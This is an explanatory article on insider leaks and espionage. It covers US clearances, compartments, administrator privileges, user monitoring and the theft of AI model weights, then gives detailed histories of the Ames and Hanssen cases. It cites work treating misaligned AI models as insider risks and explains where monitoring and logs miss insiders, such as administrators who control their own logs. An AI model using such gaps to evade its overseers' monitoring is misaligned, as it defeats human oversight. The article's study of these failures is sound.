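# Insider leaks and spying in intelligence agencies and technology firms

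## Insiders, clearances and how secrets are protected

An insider is a person whose employer or client has given them access to its systems, premises or secrets. Insiders include permanent staff, contractors and technicians who maintain another organization's network. Locks, passwords and firewalls keep strangers out, but they do little against a person who has a badge, an account and a reason to be there. Insiders have caused some of the largest known losses of secrets at US intelligence agencies, including the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency. Technology companies have also lost chip designs, source code and, more recently, the files that make up trained AI models to insiders.

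The US government's definition of an insider threat also covers accidents. The National Insider Threat Task Force, a federal body, counts any use of authorised access that harms US security, "wittingly or unwittingly" (quoted in Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*). This includes a clerk who harms security by sending a secret file to the wrong address. Most official definitions refer to "a person", but Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to extend their insider programmes to AI models that work on classified networks.

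### Leaks, espionage and trade-secret theft

At the moment of copying, a future leaker and a future spy may do exactly the same thing. The difference lies in who receives the information and what US prosecutors must prove:

- In a leak the press or the public receives it, and prosecutors must prove that the insider wilfully gave national defence information to someone not entitled to have it.
- In espionage a foreign government secretly receives it, and prosecutors must prove intent, or reason to believe, that it would injure the United States or help a foreign nation.
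- In trade-secret theft the recipient is usually a rival firm or the thief's own, and prosecutors must prove that the information had commercial value as a secret, that its owner took reasonable care of it, and that the thief meant someone else to profit (the Economic Espionage Act has a separate offence for thefts that benefit a foreign government).

The penalties for spying and leaking differ a great deal. *Gathering or delivering defense information to aid foreign government*, the espionage statute, allows a court to impose any term of years, life imprisonment or death. A death sentence requires a finding that the offence either led a foreign power to identify a US agent who died as a result, or directly concerned nuclear weapons, war plans, communications intelligence or one of a few other listed subjects. The maximum sentence for disclosing national defence information to a person not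 entitled to it is ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for Congress.

Both offences fall under the Espionage Act of 1917, but a charge under the act does not by itself mean that anyone spied for a foreign state. The Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2017) explains that no single law makes every leak of classified information a crime. Prosecutors use several statutes, and the result depends on what the insider disclosed, to whom, and with what intent. For most of the act's history, they used it almost exclusively against foreign agents and the people who supplied them with information. They later brought cases over disclosures to the press, including some where the accused claimed to be informing the public. As of 2017 the government had never prosecuted a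 traditional news organisation for publishing leaked information.

In the espionage cases, a mole is an intelligence officer or analyst who secretly works for another state's service over a long period. Counterintelligence is the work of finding and stopping foreign spies, including moles.

### How a person gets a US clearance

A security clearance is a government decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. Officials classify information as confidential if they expect its disclosure to damage national security, secret if they expect serious damage, and top secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage.

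A person can't apply for a security clearance alone. A federal agency has to sponsor them for a job that requires access to classified material, and contractors go through the same procedure as government employees. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes the steps for applicants. After a conditional job offer, the candidate fills in a long questionnaire on subjects including foreign contacts, drug use, arrests and money. The agency checks the answers against credit, citizenship and police databases. Some agencies then issue an interim clearance, so a new employee may start reading certain material before the investigation is finished.

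A background investigator then verifies the questionnaire, searches further records and, if the job requires it, interviews the candidate and people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts about 95 percent of these investigations. According to DCSA's *Investigations & Clearance Process*, the sponsoring agency decides how deep the investigation goes, based on the type of job and the harm its holder could do. In 2023 DCSA charged other agencies $420 for the lighter of the two usual clearance investigations and $5,410 for the fuller one.

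The investigator passes the file to an adjudicator, a federal employee who decides the case by weighing it against 13 published guidelines, including those on allegiance, foreign influence, finances, alcohol, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026) stress in *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* that few things automatically disqualify a person. Adjudicators consider a person's whole life, so an old debt or arrest may count for little if the candidate reported it honestly and has since put things right. Most agencies do not use a polygraph, or lie detector, whose accuracy researchers dispute, but some intelligence and law-enforcement agencies require one.

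Clearance decisions are based on a person's past, and people change. For decades, the government therefore repeated the background check every five to ten years, and at least every five for top secret clearances. The moles of the 1980s and 1990s worked under this system, and for years at a time nobody had to check their bank accounts. The government has since moved to continuous vetting, which uses automated record checks on cleared staff. Smith (2026) reports in *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* that, for defence contractors, an updated questionnaire every five years has replaced the periodic reinvestigation.

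About 4.2 million people held a security clearance in October 2019, some 1.38 million of them at the top-secret level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). Contractors, along with a few people the count could not categorize, held nearly half of the top-secret clearances. The total has remained about that size. Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, told a House subcommittee that it was over four million, in testimony reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*. She added that a top-secret clearance takes more than 200 days. The process is slow and selective, but so many people pass it that a clearance alone cannot determine who may read a particular secret.

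### Need to know and compartments

A security clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information but does not by itself give access to it. The person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that their work requires the information. According to the government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, some people who pass the vetting get no access until their agency decides that their duties require it.

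*Access to Classified Information*, a 1995 presidential order, makes the authorised holder of information responsible for judging whether somebody else needs it. This suits paper files, because an officer with a folder in a safe can ask a colleague why he wants to see it. On a shared network, an administrator sets the folder's permissions in advance, often for a whole department, and the software then opens the file for anyone on the list without anyone asking whether they need it.

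Agencies also divide their most sensitive material into compartments, each open only to people on a named access list. Sensitive Compartmented Information covers intelligence sources and methods, and Special Access Programs cover particular projects. Neither is a level above top secret. An analyst with a top-secret clearance and a place on the list for one satellite programme still may not read reports from human agents in Moscow. If that analyst turns out to be a spy, the loss should not extend to other compartments.

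Dividing secrets into compartments often does not limit what one insider can betray, partly because agencies also need to share information. Analysts who cannot see each other's material cannot put it together, and federal rules require agency heads to make classified information as accessible as possible to those who qualify. Some jobs also require access to several compartments. A counterintelligence officer who checks whether a foreign source is genuine has to know who the source is, which makes that officer a far more valuable recruit for the other side than most people of higher rank.

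### Administrators, monitoring and removable media

System administrators have access across compartments too, for a different reason. An administrator is the usual example of a privileged user, a person who can change access rights, logs or data that ordinary users cannot. Administrators decide which files each user can open, create and delete accounts, reset passwords, install software, and run the backups that contain everybody's work. On many systems they can read any unencrypted file on the machines they maintain, whether or not their task requires it. The need-to-know rule still applies to them, but the software on these systems does not enforce it.

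Insiders can also shut other people out. Terry Childs, the principal network engineer in San Francisco's telecommunications department, had legitimate control of the city's fibre-optic network. Pistillo and colleagues list him among the well-known insider cases because he denied the city administrative control over parts of that network.

Organisations can limit some of an administrator's power. They can send logs to a separate machine on which the administrator has no rights, encrypt files with keys that other staff hold, grant high privileges for an hour at a time, or require a second authorised person for sensitive actions (the two-person rule). Employers adopt these measures late, largely because each one slows down the people who keep the systems running.

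User activity monitoring means recording and reviewing what individual users do on a system. It typically covers log-ins, files opened, searches, printing, copying and attached devices. Some products also capture keystrokes or images of the screen. The software compares this activity with fixed rules or the user's own habits, and raises an alert when, for example, a person who usually opens ten documents a day opens a thousand. Monitoring only produces records and alerts, so somebody has to review them, know enough about the person's job to see what looks wrong, and have the authority to act. An insider who takes only material they handle in their normal work may never trigger an alert.

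Removable-media controls make a computer block USB sticks, phones and writable discs, or accept only encrypted, employer-issued drives and log every file copied onto them. They do not stop an insider from taking paper documents, photographing the screen or memorising information, and earlier spies relied heavily on paper.

### Model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them can run it. A large model has billions or trillions of weights, which the developer adjusts by feeding the model enormous amounts of data until its output improves. This training is very expensive, but copying the weights costs almost nothing. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A company can replace a stolen password or encryption key, but it cannot disable stolen weights, because the copy runs on the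 thief's own computers without contacting the owner. Nor can the owner stop the thief from retraining the model to remove its safety restrictions, or find out how many more copies exist. A court can order the thief to delete the file, but nobody can show that it was the last copy. Copying also leaves the original in place, so there is no missing file to alert the owner to the theft.

### Detection lag, and an invented case

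If a loss is permanent, it matters a great deal how soon somebody notices the person behind it. Detection lag is the time from an insider's first harmful act to the employer or the state identifying that person. Detection has several stages, which fail for different reasons. The first warning sign is the earliest thing a careful colleague or reviewer could have acted on, whether or not anyone did. Suspicion of a loss comes when the organisation realises that secrets are getting out, for example because an agent disappears or a document appears in a newspaper. Identification comes when investigators settle on a name, which may be well before an arrest. Years can pass between suspicion and identification while an agency searches for a mole it knows it has. The starting date is often uncertain, since it may rest on what the insider later admitted, and an earlier undiscovered act would make the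 true lag longer.

Suppose that an analyst, Lena Marsh, works for a contractor on a secret radar. She has a top-secret clearance and is one of sixty people on the compartment's access list. She opens the design file because her work requires it. The controls correctly allow this, and the monitoring software logs it. Shortening the access list is the only change that might have stopped her, but even a shorter list would have included her.

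On 9 March she opens thirty files from a neighbouring project she doesn't work on. Tighter folder permissions would have blocked her, but the folder is open to the whole compartment. The next control is monitoring, which raises an alert that goes into a queue. The following day she plugs in a USB stick, and her computer rejects it and logs the attempt. She prints the files instead, and the print server records her name and the time. That evening she carries the pages out in her bag. This is exfiltration, moving data out of the systems where it is meant to stay, and the last control her employer has is a bag search at the door. A week later she hands the pages to a foreign intelligence officer, which makes it espionage, whereas giving them to a reporter would have made it a leak.

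In September an allied government reports that details of the radar have reached a foreign capital. Investigators begin with sixty names, work through the print logs, and identify Marsh in mid-January. The detection lag is a little over ten months. For about six of those months nobody knew of any loss, and for nearly four her employer knew of it but not who was responsible. The first warning sign appeared on the first day, and a reviewer who read the alert that afternoon could have stopped her before any pages left the building.

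If Marsh had been the system administrator, she could have set the folder permissions, the USB rule and the print log herself. The investigators would then have needed a copy of the logs on a machine she did not run.

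## Aldrich Ames at the CIA, 1985 to 1994

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, spied for almost nine years, first for the Soviet Union and then for Russia. He betrayed nearly all the agents the CIA was running against the Soviet Union. The FBI arrested him in February 1994. The CIA Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, reported on the case that September. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994) in November, relying heavily on the Inspector General's findings.

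### Ames's post and his first approach

Ames, whose father had also worked for the CIA, joined full time in 1962 as a clerk and later trained as an operations officer, someone who recruits and runs foreign agents. He was good at paperwork but recruited poorly, and in Mexico City from 1981 to 1983 he developed few sources and drank heavily. He nevertheless became chief of the counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations at headquarters in September 1983. His task was to judge whether the agency's Soviet agents were genuine and whether the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, had discovered any of them. The job gave him access to every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence officers, so a stricter need-to-know rule would not have prevented him from learning about them.

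From 1984, Ames met Soviet embassy officials in Washington to assess them as possible recruits. His immediate supervisor, the CIA's local office and the FBI had all approved the meetings. Senior managers in his division later said they hadn't known about them and would have forbidden them.

Ames's divorce left him owing about $46,000 in settlement payments, credit card bills and other debts, although he later conceded that his position had not been truly desperate. On 16 April 1985 he walked into the Soviet embassy and handed the duty officer an envelope for the senior KGB officer there. In it he described two or three Soviets who had offered their services to the CIA. Ames considered this information worthless, because the CIA believed the KGB controlled these people. He also enclosed a page from an internal directory with his own name highlighted, and asked for $50,000. A month later Sergey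 Chuvakhin, an arms-control specialist at the embassy whom Ames had permission to meet, gave him the money in cash.

Ames told the committee's chairman that he had planned a single swindle. But he told the FBI that, in retrospect, he had left the first letter open-ended, so that the Soviets would expect more.

Ames gave the Soviets more on 13 June 1985, when he handed Chuvakhin documents identifying over ten of the most valuable CIA and FBI sources. Nobody had asked him for the documents or promised him further payment. One source was a KGB officer in Moscow who had told the CIA about "spy dust", an invisible substance the KGB used to track American officials. Ames later said that he had partly been protecting himself, since agents inside the KGB were most likely to learn about him and warn the CIA. He had carried five to seven pounds of papers out of headquarters in plastic bags. The CIA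 had introduced random exit checks in the late 1970s but soon dropped them because staff found them inconvenient.

The KGB then paid him $20,000 to $50,000 at regular meetings and, late in 1985, promised him another $2 million. By May 1989 he had received about $1.8 million, according to a statement the KGB prepared for him. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence put the total at roughly $2.5 million. Between April 1985 and November 1993 he spent at least $1.4 million, while his take-home pay was $336,164.

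### The losses and the rival explanations

CIA officers first sensed trouble in May 1985, when Moscow suddenly recalled one of their sources. By January 1986 they had learned that the Soviets had arrested, and would later execute, three of the CIA's most important agents. More losses followed, and in January 1987 the division's head of Soviet counterintelligence wrote that he knew of no surviving Soviet case producing anything worthwhile. After Ames's arrest, the committee counted ten executed sources and more than a hundred compromised operations.

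The speed of the arrests misled the CIA. Its counterintelligence officers assumed that the KGB would never draw attention to a mole by arresting everyone he named at once. According to Ames, his handlers agreed that the rapid arrests were dangerous and told him they regretted them, but said their political leaders had felt they had little choice.

Edward Lee Howard, whom the CIA had trained for a posting to Moscow and then dismissed in 1983, had also betrayed some of the same operations to the KGB. In August 1985 a KGB defector, Vitaly Yurchenko, supplied the clue that exposed him, and Howard fled the country the next month. Ames was one of the three officers who debriefed Yurchenko, and he passed everything he heard to the KGB. Howard's betrayal explained part of the damage, but he had never known about the three arrested agents. By the end of 1985 the officers in the Soviet division understood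 that he could not have caused all of it.

According to the CIA Inspector General, the CIA considered three explanations for the rest. The KGB might have broken into the agency's communications or its Moscow station, the agents or their handlers might have made mistakes, or there might be a mole. Tests of the communications in late 1985 drew no response from the KGB. A senior officer then reviewed the files and reported that each lost case had its own problems that could explain the loss. The agency never entirely gave up this conclusion, though it was an odd one to draw from so many losses in so short a time.

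In December 1986 a Marine guard, Clayton Lonetree, confessed that he had had a relationship with the KGB while serving at the Moscow embassy. A fellow guard told investigators that Lonetree had let KGB officers into the building, then retracted the statement. CIA staff spent months examining the possibility that intruders had read the Moscow station's files, but most of them had abandoned the theory by August 1987.

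The KGB, meanwhile, was planting false explanations. It spread word that Howard was mainly to blame, and made an agent already under arrest contact someone in the United States as if he were free. In June 1988 a KGB officer gave the CIA innocent-sounding accounts of how five of the agents had been caught, and analysts worked on his story for two years. Some CIA officers had suspected a pattern of deception as early as 1986, but they did not ask whom the KGB was trying to protect.

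### A search without a list of suspects

In January 1986 the Soviet division sharply restricted access to its new cases. The new agents seemed to survive, and some officers later concluded that whatever had caused the losses had stopped.

The CIA did not set up a task force until October 1986. It had four members, including two retired officers brought back for the job. Managers kept it small so that a mole would be less likely to hear of it, and they chose people who knew Soviet operations without requiring training in investigation or finance. The group looked for common features in the lost cases. It did not draw up a formal list of suspects or investigate likely individuals, though one official in the Soviet division had begged his superiors to "investigate it, not study it".

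The FBI, which had lost two sources, ran a separate team of six. The two groups met regularly but did not jointly review the CIA employees with access until 1991. Between 1988 and 1990 the search nearly stopped, as investigators helped set up a new Counterintelligence Center and worked on other matters.

### What his colleagues saw

Ames was careless both as a spy and as an employee. In 1976 he left a briefcase on a New York subway train with papers that could have exposed a Soviet agent. By July 1985 he had stopped filing reports on his meetings with Chuvakhin. The FBI asked for them two or three times, then dropped the matter. He took Rosario Casas, the Colombian who became his second wife, to the safe house where he and his colleagues were questioning Yurchenko. In Rome, where he worked from 1986 to 1989, one supervisor recalled that he was drunk about three times a week. After an embassy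 reception in 1987 he passed out in the street and woke up in hospital. The CIA never officially reprimanded him during his 31-year career.

Several managers told the CIA Inspector General that Ames did not stand out among the heavy drinkers in the clandestine service, and the inspector general accepted that alcohol abuse does not predict espionage. Ames's drinking should still have kept him out of the Soviet branch, whose managers took him on without hearing about his record in Mexico City. The counterintelligence staff recommended moving him to a less sensitive post because he planned to marry a foreigner. The head of operations agreed, but nobody moved him. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence dates the recommendation to February 1985, two months before Ames walked into the Soviet embassy.

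Ames's finances were a better clue. In November 1989 a colleague reported that Ames, who had seemed short of cash before his posting to Rome, was now living far beyond his salary. The colleague knew that Ames had had access to the lost cases and that Rosario's family was not rich. An investigator found that Ames, who earned less than $70,000 a year, had bought a $540,000 house in Arlington, Virginia, with no record of a mortgage. The Treasury supplied details of three large cash transactions.

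Only one investigator was assigned to the search. In January 1990 he left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over his work. When he came back, his superiors sent him abroad to follow other leads. He also had reason to be cautious. In 1988 he had looked into another employee of the Soviet division who spent more than he earned, and the extra money had turned out to be a spouse's inheritance. Ames gave a similar explanation, saying that his money came from his wife's family in Colombia.

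In December 1990 the investigator asked the Office of Security, which vets CIA staff, to re-examine Ames. It checked his account at one credit union and found nothing unusual. Its officials later said they hadn't known the law allowed them to ask other institutions. A CIA officer in Bogotá reported in July 1991 that Rosario's family was prominent and had donated land worth several million dollars. This seemed to support Ames's story at the time, but the committee later called the Bogotá inquiries shoddy and their results inaccurate.

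### The polygraphs of 1986 and 1991

Ames took a routine polygraph test on 2 May 1986, about a year after he began spying. He reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had ever tried to recruit him. He explained that he worked on such approaches himself and worried that the Soviets might try one on him in Rome. The examiner asked more about this, ran the test again and passed him. FBI specialists who reviewed the charts in 1993 judged that the examiner had never resolved the reaction. They also saw signs of deception in Ames's answers about disclosing secrets.

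In his second polygraph test, on 12 April 1991, Ames showed deception when asked whether he was concealing contacts with foreigners. After several hours the examiner stopped and recorded the test as incomplete. Four days later a different examiner tested him again, saw no reaction and passed him.

The Office of Security completed a thorough background investigation of Ames on the day of the first session. One person interviewed said he would not be surprised if Ames were a spy, and others said that Ames had bought his house with cash and lived beyond what his salary could explain. Neither examiner received the findings. They asked only the standard questions about money, partly because the Counterintelligence Center wanted the test to look routine. The first examiner noted that he was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation".

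Former CIA examiners blamed how the polygraph sessions were conducted rather than how the charts were read. They argued that their colleagues had been too friendly and that a person who does not fear detection may not react. The inspector general put more weight on the failure to share information. Investigators took the polygraph result, together with the background report, as clearing Ames, and they put his case aside that autumn.

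### Deposits, meetings and the FBI case

The search restarted in April 1991, when two CIA officers who had worked on the losses from the beginning proposed a new effort and the FBI offered to join it. Two FBI agents moved into the Counterintelligence Center. The joint team identified 198 CIA employees who had had access to the lost cases and selected 29 for closer attention. Every member of the team listed Ames as a suspect, although some suspected other people more.

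Investigators interviewed Ames that November. He twice volunteered that he had once left his office safe unlocked, apparently to offer an innocent explanation for the losses, which made them more suspicious. One of the CIA investigators began a detailed chronology of his movements. A computer search found Ames's old reports on Chuvakhin, and the FBI's Washington field office had records of many more meetings between the two men that Ames had never reported.

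In the spring of 1992 the team returned to Ames's finances, this time using a law that let the CIA request his bank and credit card records. His credit card bills ran as high as $30,000 a month. The bank records arrived in August, and many of the deposits from 1985 and 1986 matched the dates on which Ames had met Chuvakhin. He had usually split the cash into amounts under $10,000 to avoid the reports that banks must file on larger sums. In October, seven and a half years after Ames first approached the embassy, the team traced most of his wire transfers to a Swiss account. By then its members were fairly sure he was the spy.

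The FBI formed an investigative team in March 1993 and later tapped Ames's telephone, searched his office and put a tracking device in his car. That September, agents found a torn note in his rubbish that referred to a secret meeting in Bogotá. In October they searched his house and found messages to the KGB on his computer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Informant Credited With Unmasking CIA Spy* (1994), information from a former Communist intelligence officer allowed the FBI to focus on Ames in May 1993. The committee's public account, which the CIA reviewed for secrets before publication, does not mention this. If the newspaper's sources were right, the informant strengthened a case that had already begun with the bank records.

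Ames kept his access to secrets throughout this period. In October 1990 he moved to the Counterintelligence Center, the office that was looking for the mole, where he could read about double-agent operations. He transferred to the Counternarcotics Center in December 1991, and in 1993 a change to the computer system there let him copy secret cables onto floppy disks, a function that was disabled on other terminals in the operations directorate. By then the FBI wanted him to keep his access so that he would not suspect anything.

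Ames was due to attend a conference in Moscow in late February 1994, and the FBI thought it too risky to let him go. Agents arrested him outside his house on 21 February. He and his wife, Rosario, pleaded guilty on 28 April. The court sentenced him to life in prison and later sentenced her to 63 months.

### Negligence, or several plausible causes

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence accused both the CIA and individuals within it of "gross negligence". The inspector general had recommended that 23 current and former officials be held accountable for the failures. James Woolsey, the director, reprimanded 11 of them, seven of whom had already retired, but did not dismiss or demote anyone. The Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Sharply Rebukes CIA in Ames Case* (1994) reported that the House intelligence committee also blamed a series of management failures.

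The losses had several plausible explanations at the time, especially in the early years, and no single one would have fitted every case neatly. In mid-1988 the CIA counted 16 lost agents. Howard had certainly known of three and might have known of seven more, which left six he could not have betrayed. Even the 1994 inquiries missed one cause, since Robert Hanssen at the FBI had also betrayed some of the agents on Ames's list.

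But uncertainty about the cause did not justify delaying a list of the people with access. In a related inquiry, prompted by a vague report that the KGB had a source in one CIA office, an investigator had reviewed more than 90 of the office's employees. Until 1991, nobody did the same for the people with access to the cases known to be lost. A list made in 1986 would not have identified Ames by itself, since the later one had 198 names. However, comparing it with the FBI's records of who was meeting Soviet officials in Washington would probably have made him hard to overlook.

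The defence is much weaker for the period after November 1989, when investigators knew that Ames had a house with no mortgage, and they had the legal power to see his bank records. The CIA Inspector General concluded that understaffing the financial inquiry had by itself delayed identifying Ames by at least two years.

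## Robert Hanssen at the FBI, 1979 to 2001

Robert Hanssen, an FBI supervisor, spied for Moscow on and off from November 1979, less than four years after he joined the bureau, until February 2001, two months before he had to retire. He betrayed some of the same people as Ames, whose arrest in 1994 seemed to explain most of the CIA's and the FBI's losses of Soviet sources.

Two official inquiries examined how Hanssen had gone undetected for so long. William Webster, a former head of both the FBI and the CIA, chaired the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs, which published *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002). The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General published a fuller account, *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003). Both inquiries interviewed Hanssen, who had agreed to cooperate as part of his guilty plea.

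### Three periods of spying

Hanssen had been a Chicago policeman and qualified as an accountant before he joined the FBI in 1976. He managed people badly but was unusually good with computers, and in 1979 the New York office put him in charge of its counterintelligence database. He also spent hours in the office's closed file room, reading Soviet espionage cases that had nothing to do with his work, and learned the identities of some of the FBI's best sources.

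That November he delivered a package to an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, at a Soviet trade organisation. Over the next year and a half he sold the GRU several secrets, including the identity of one of its own officers, code-named Top Hat, who had long spied for the FBI. According to the Webster Commission, Hanssen feared that Top Hat might expose him. Ames later named Top Hat too, and the Soviets eventually executed the officer.

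In the spring of 1981, Bonnie Hanssen found her husband reading a GRU message in their basement. He played down what he had done and confessed to a priest. According to Hanssen, the priest told him he did not have to turn himself in but suggested giving the GRU's money to charity. Hanssen then broke off contact with the GRU.

Hanssen resumed spying in October 1985, this time for the KGB, which he thought was more professional and paid better. He offered a box of documents for $100,000 and received $50,000. He also named three Soviet intelligence officers who were working for the United States: Boris Yuzhin, Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov. Ames had already named Motorin and Martynov to the KGB in June, so Hanssen's letter independently confirmed that they were spies. The Soviets executed both men and sentenced Yuzhin to fifteen years' hard labour.

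Over the next six years Hanssen handed over thousands of pages and dozens of computer disks covering US strategy for a nuclear war, intelligence budgets, the FBI's double-agent operations and the whereabouts of KGB defectors in the United States. To copy a top-secret volume on the response to a nuclear attack, he once took it out of headquarters, photographed it in the back seat of his car and put it back. He also told the KGB that the FBI was investigating Felix Bloch, a senior State Department official whom it suspected of spying. Bloch's handlers warned him, and he escaped prosecution.

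Hanssen again stopped spying in December 1991 and later said he had done so out of guilt. The Justice Department inspector general doubted this, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and Hanssen knew that the FBI and the CIA had begun a new search for a mole. In July 1993 he approached a GRU officer in the garage of the man's apartment building, said that he was an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB, and offered him a package, which the officer refused. The Russian government, which apparently took the approach for an American provocation, lodged a protest. The FBI opened an investigation, and Hanssen followed its progress on the bureau's computer system until the investigation failed.

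Hanssen began his third period of spying in 1999, when he was heavily in debt. He aimed to make $100,000 and received $50,000 that August. In November 2000 he made his largest delivery, between 500 and 1,000 sheets of photocopied material.

### Payments and anonymity

According to the Webster Commission, he received a total of about $600,000 in cash and diamonds, plus two Rolex watches. The Russians also said that they had deposited about $800,000 for him in a Moscow bank. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and others give a figure of $1.4 million, which seems to be the sum of the two, but there is no sign that he ever drew on the Moscow money.

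Hanssen never told his handlers his name. The KGB knew him as "Ramon Garcia", and he did not mention his earlier work for the GRU. He communicated by post and through dead drops, hidden places where one side leaves a package for the other to collect. A KGB officer who defected could therefore have told the Americans what the mole had delivered, but not who he was.

Hanssen's packages contained clues to his identity. He had told the GRU that he was an FBI agent, and around 1990 he was picking up inspection reports at the field offices he visited and sending them to the KGB. In 1991 he suggested that the KGB recruit his closest friend, Jack Hoschouer, a US military attaché.

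### Why internal checks missed him

The FBI never gave Hanssen a polygraph test during his 25-year career. It began testing applicants in 1994 but exempted nearly everyone already on its staff. After Ames's arrest, managers in the National Security Division asked for random tests, but the bureau's most senior officials refused, largely because they feared that innocent people would fail. A test might not have caught Hanssen, since Ames had passed two.

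Investigators would have had more to find in Hanssen's finances. The 1995 presidential order on access to classified information also provided for detailed financial disclosure, but the FBI required it only from certain senior staff. Hanssen kept up to $100,000 at a time in a gym bag in his bedroom closet. He deposited other large sums in a savings account in his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters, and explained his spending with stories about family wealth and good investments.

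In August 1990 Mark Wauck, an FBI agent in Chicago and Hanssen's brother-in-law, heard that Hanssen's wife, Bonnie, had found $5,000 in a dresser drawer. He reported this and other suspicions about Hanssen to a supervisor, who dismissed them. No rule required the supervisor to pass them on. The two men remember the conversation very differently, but the Justice Department inspector general believed that Wauck had said enough to justify some follow-up.

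Hanssen had his only background reinvestigation in 1996, after twenty years instead of the required five. One person told the investigators that his wife's wealthy family helped the couple, while another said he had money troubles. Someone else said he was friends with a Soviet defector. A supervisor said he was in the "doghouse" with a senior official over a matter involving a foreign intelligence service. Nobody pursued any of this. The investigators had no access to his credit reports or security file, and their job did not include analysing the comments they collected.

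Hanssen's security file would not have helped much, because his managers had left his breaches out of it. In 1992 he broke into the computer of the head of the Soviet intelligence section, then reported the break-in. He said he had done it to show that security was weak, and his superiors accepted this explanation. Some years later, technicians found a password-breaking program on his office computer. He said he had needed it to install a colour printer, and he was not punished.

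### Searches in the case system

In February 1995 the FBI sent Hanssen to the State Department as its liaison to the office that deals with foreign missions. The work took a few hours a day. For six years nobody supervised him or wrote him a performance evaluation, but he had a desktop computer connected to Automated Case Support, the system the FBI introduced that year to hold the records of its investigations.

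Hanssen used this system with the ordinary rights of a headquarters supervisor. The Webster Commission found no sign that he had administrator access or hacked into any file. An agent could restrict a case to the people working on it or to the office where it began, but the FBI had trained its staff so poorly that many at headquarters did not know these restrictions existed. Of the thousands of files Hanssen opened, about 500 should have been more tightly restricted. Much of the rest was open to most of the bureau. Hanssen told the commission that "any clerk in the Bureau could come up with stuff on that system."

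He also used the system to look for signs that the FBI had noticed him. He searched for several spellings of his name, his home address and the sites of his dead drops. He also searched for members of the Clinton family more than twenty times. The system logged these searches, but the FBI examined a user's log only after someone had made an allegation against that user, and it traced Hanssen's searches after his arrest. His repeated searches for a dead drop site in a Virginia park would have been very hard to explain, unlike a bank deposit, which an agent can attribute to an invented rich relative.

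Some agents had distrusted the system from the beginning. When the New York office assessed it before it was introduced, an intern from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with an ordinary user's access got into several restricted files in one afternoon. The office then generally refused to upload certain national-security material, against bureau policy. Hanssen's searches endangered only two of its human sources, while the Washington office, which had uploaded more, lost many. The refusal protected New York's sources but also kept potentially useful information from other investigators.

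### The accusation of Brian Kelley

In the spring of 1999, Hanssen found the FBI's most important Russian espionage case in the FBI's computer system. It was the search for a mole, who was in fact Hanssen himself. Agents had meant to keep the case out of the system, but some had uploaded documents by mistake. The suspect was a CIA officer, and Hanssen worked out his name within a day. Hanssen later said he had resumed spying partly to warn the Russians and so "save" the man.

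The suspect was Brian Kelley, a CIA counterintelligence officer. The FBI had focused on him after years of failing to search thoroughly for a spy among its own employees. In 1986, after losing Motorin and Martynov, it formed a six-person task force. The task force found document controls so poor that nobody could establish which FBI employees had known about the two men, yet it reported in September 1987 that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the bureau. A second team reviewed old allegations in chronological order. It had only reached the 1960s by late 1988 and never got to the recent losses. The joint team that exposed Ames listed CIA employees with access to the lost cases but made no comparable list for the FBI.

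After Ames's arrest, the FBI looked for a second mole and settled on Kelley because someone had compromised the Bloch investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brian Kelley dies at 68; veteran counterspy broke Russian code* (2011). Kelley had broken that case. He told CBS News' *To Catch A Spy* that only about seven people at the CIA had known about the case and that the investigators had ruled out all the others.

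Investigators secretly searched Kelley's house, tapped his telephones and watched him around the clock. They gave him a polygraph test on a pretext, and he passed. Then an FBI agent posing as a Russian officer came to his door and offered him a passport and a way out of the country. Kelley reported the visit the next morning to a senior FBI official, not knowing that this official was running the investigation into him. His lawyer, John Moustakas, said that the investigators took both the passed polygraph and the report as proof that Kelley was an exceptionally skilled spy.

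In August 1999 the FBI confronted Kelley at CIA headquarters with a hand-drawn map of a park near his home where its agents had seen Russian officers. The agents thought the marks on it showed his drop sites, but Kelley recognised them as his jogging routes. Hanssen lived even closer to the park. In February 1999, agents had also asked one of Kelley's colleagues whether Kelley talked about diamonds or went to strip clubs. Both details fitted Hanssen, who had taken payment in diamonds and spent some of the KGB's money on a stripper.

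The CIA suspended Kelley on full pay, and he spent about a year and a half at home expecting arrest. Officials told him he might face a capital charge, according to The Bend Bulletin's *Brian Kelley, 68, U.S. agent accused of being KGB spy* (2011). Agents told his children and sisters that he worked for Russia. The author Pete Earley, who knew Kelley, writes that one agent told Kelley's son that his father was "worse than Aldrich Ames", and that many of Kelley's CIA friends shunned him.

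About eight of the 25 or so investigators believed Kelley, CBS News reported. Several senior FBI managers also had serious doubts, but they let the bureau send the Justice Department a 70-page report describing him as a damaging mole and ask whether prosecutors could charge him. The Justice Department inspector general considered the initial focus on Kelley understandable, but faulted the squad for not reconsidering when a long investigation produced no conclusive evidence.

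David Szady, who led the search for the mole, told CBS that the leads had kept pointing to the CIA. The inspector general found that the FBI also had information suggesting the mole was one of its own employees, but that it did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of them as part of the search until late 2000.

### The Russian file

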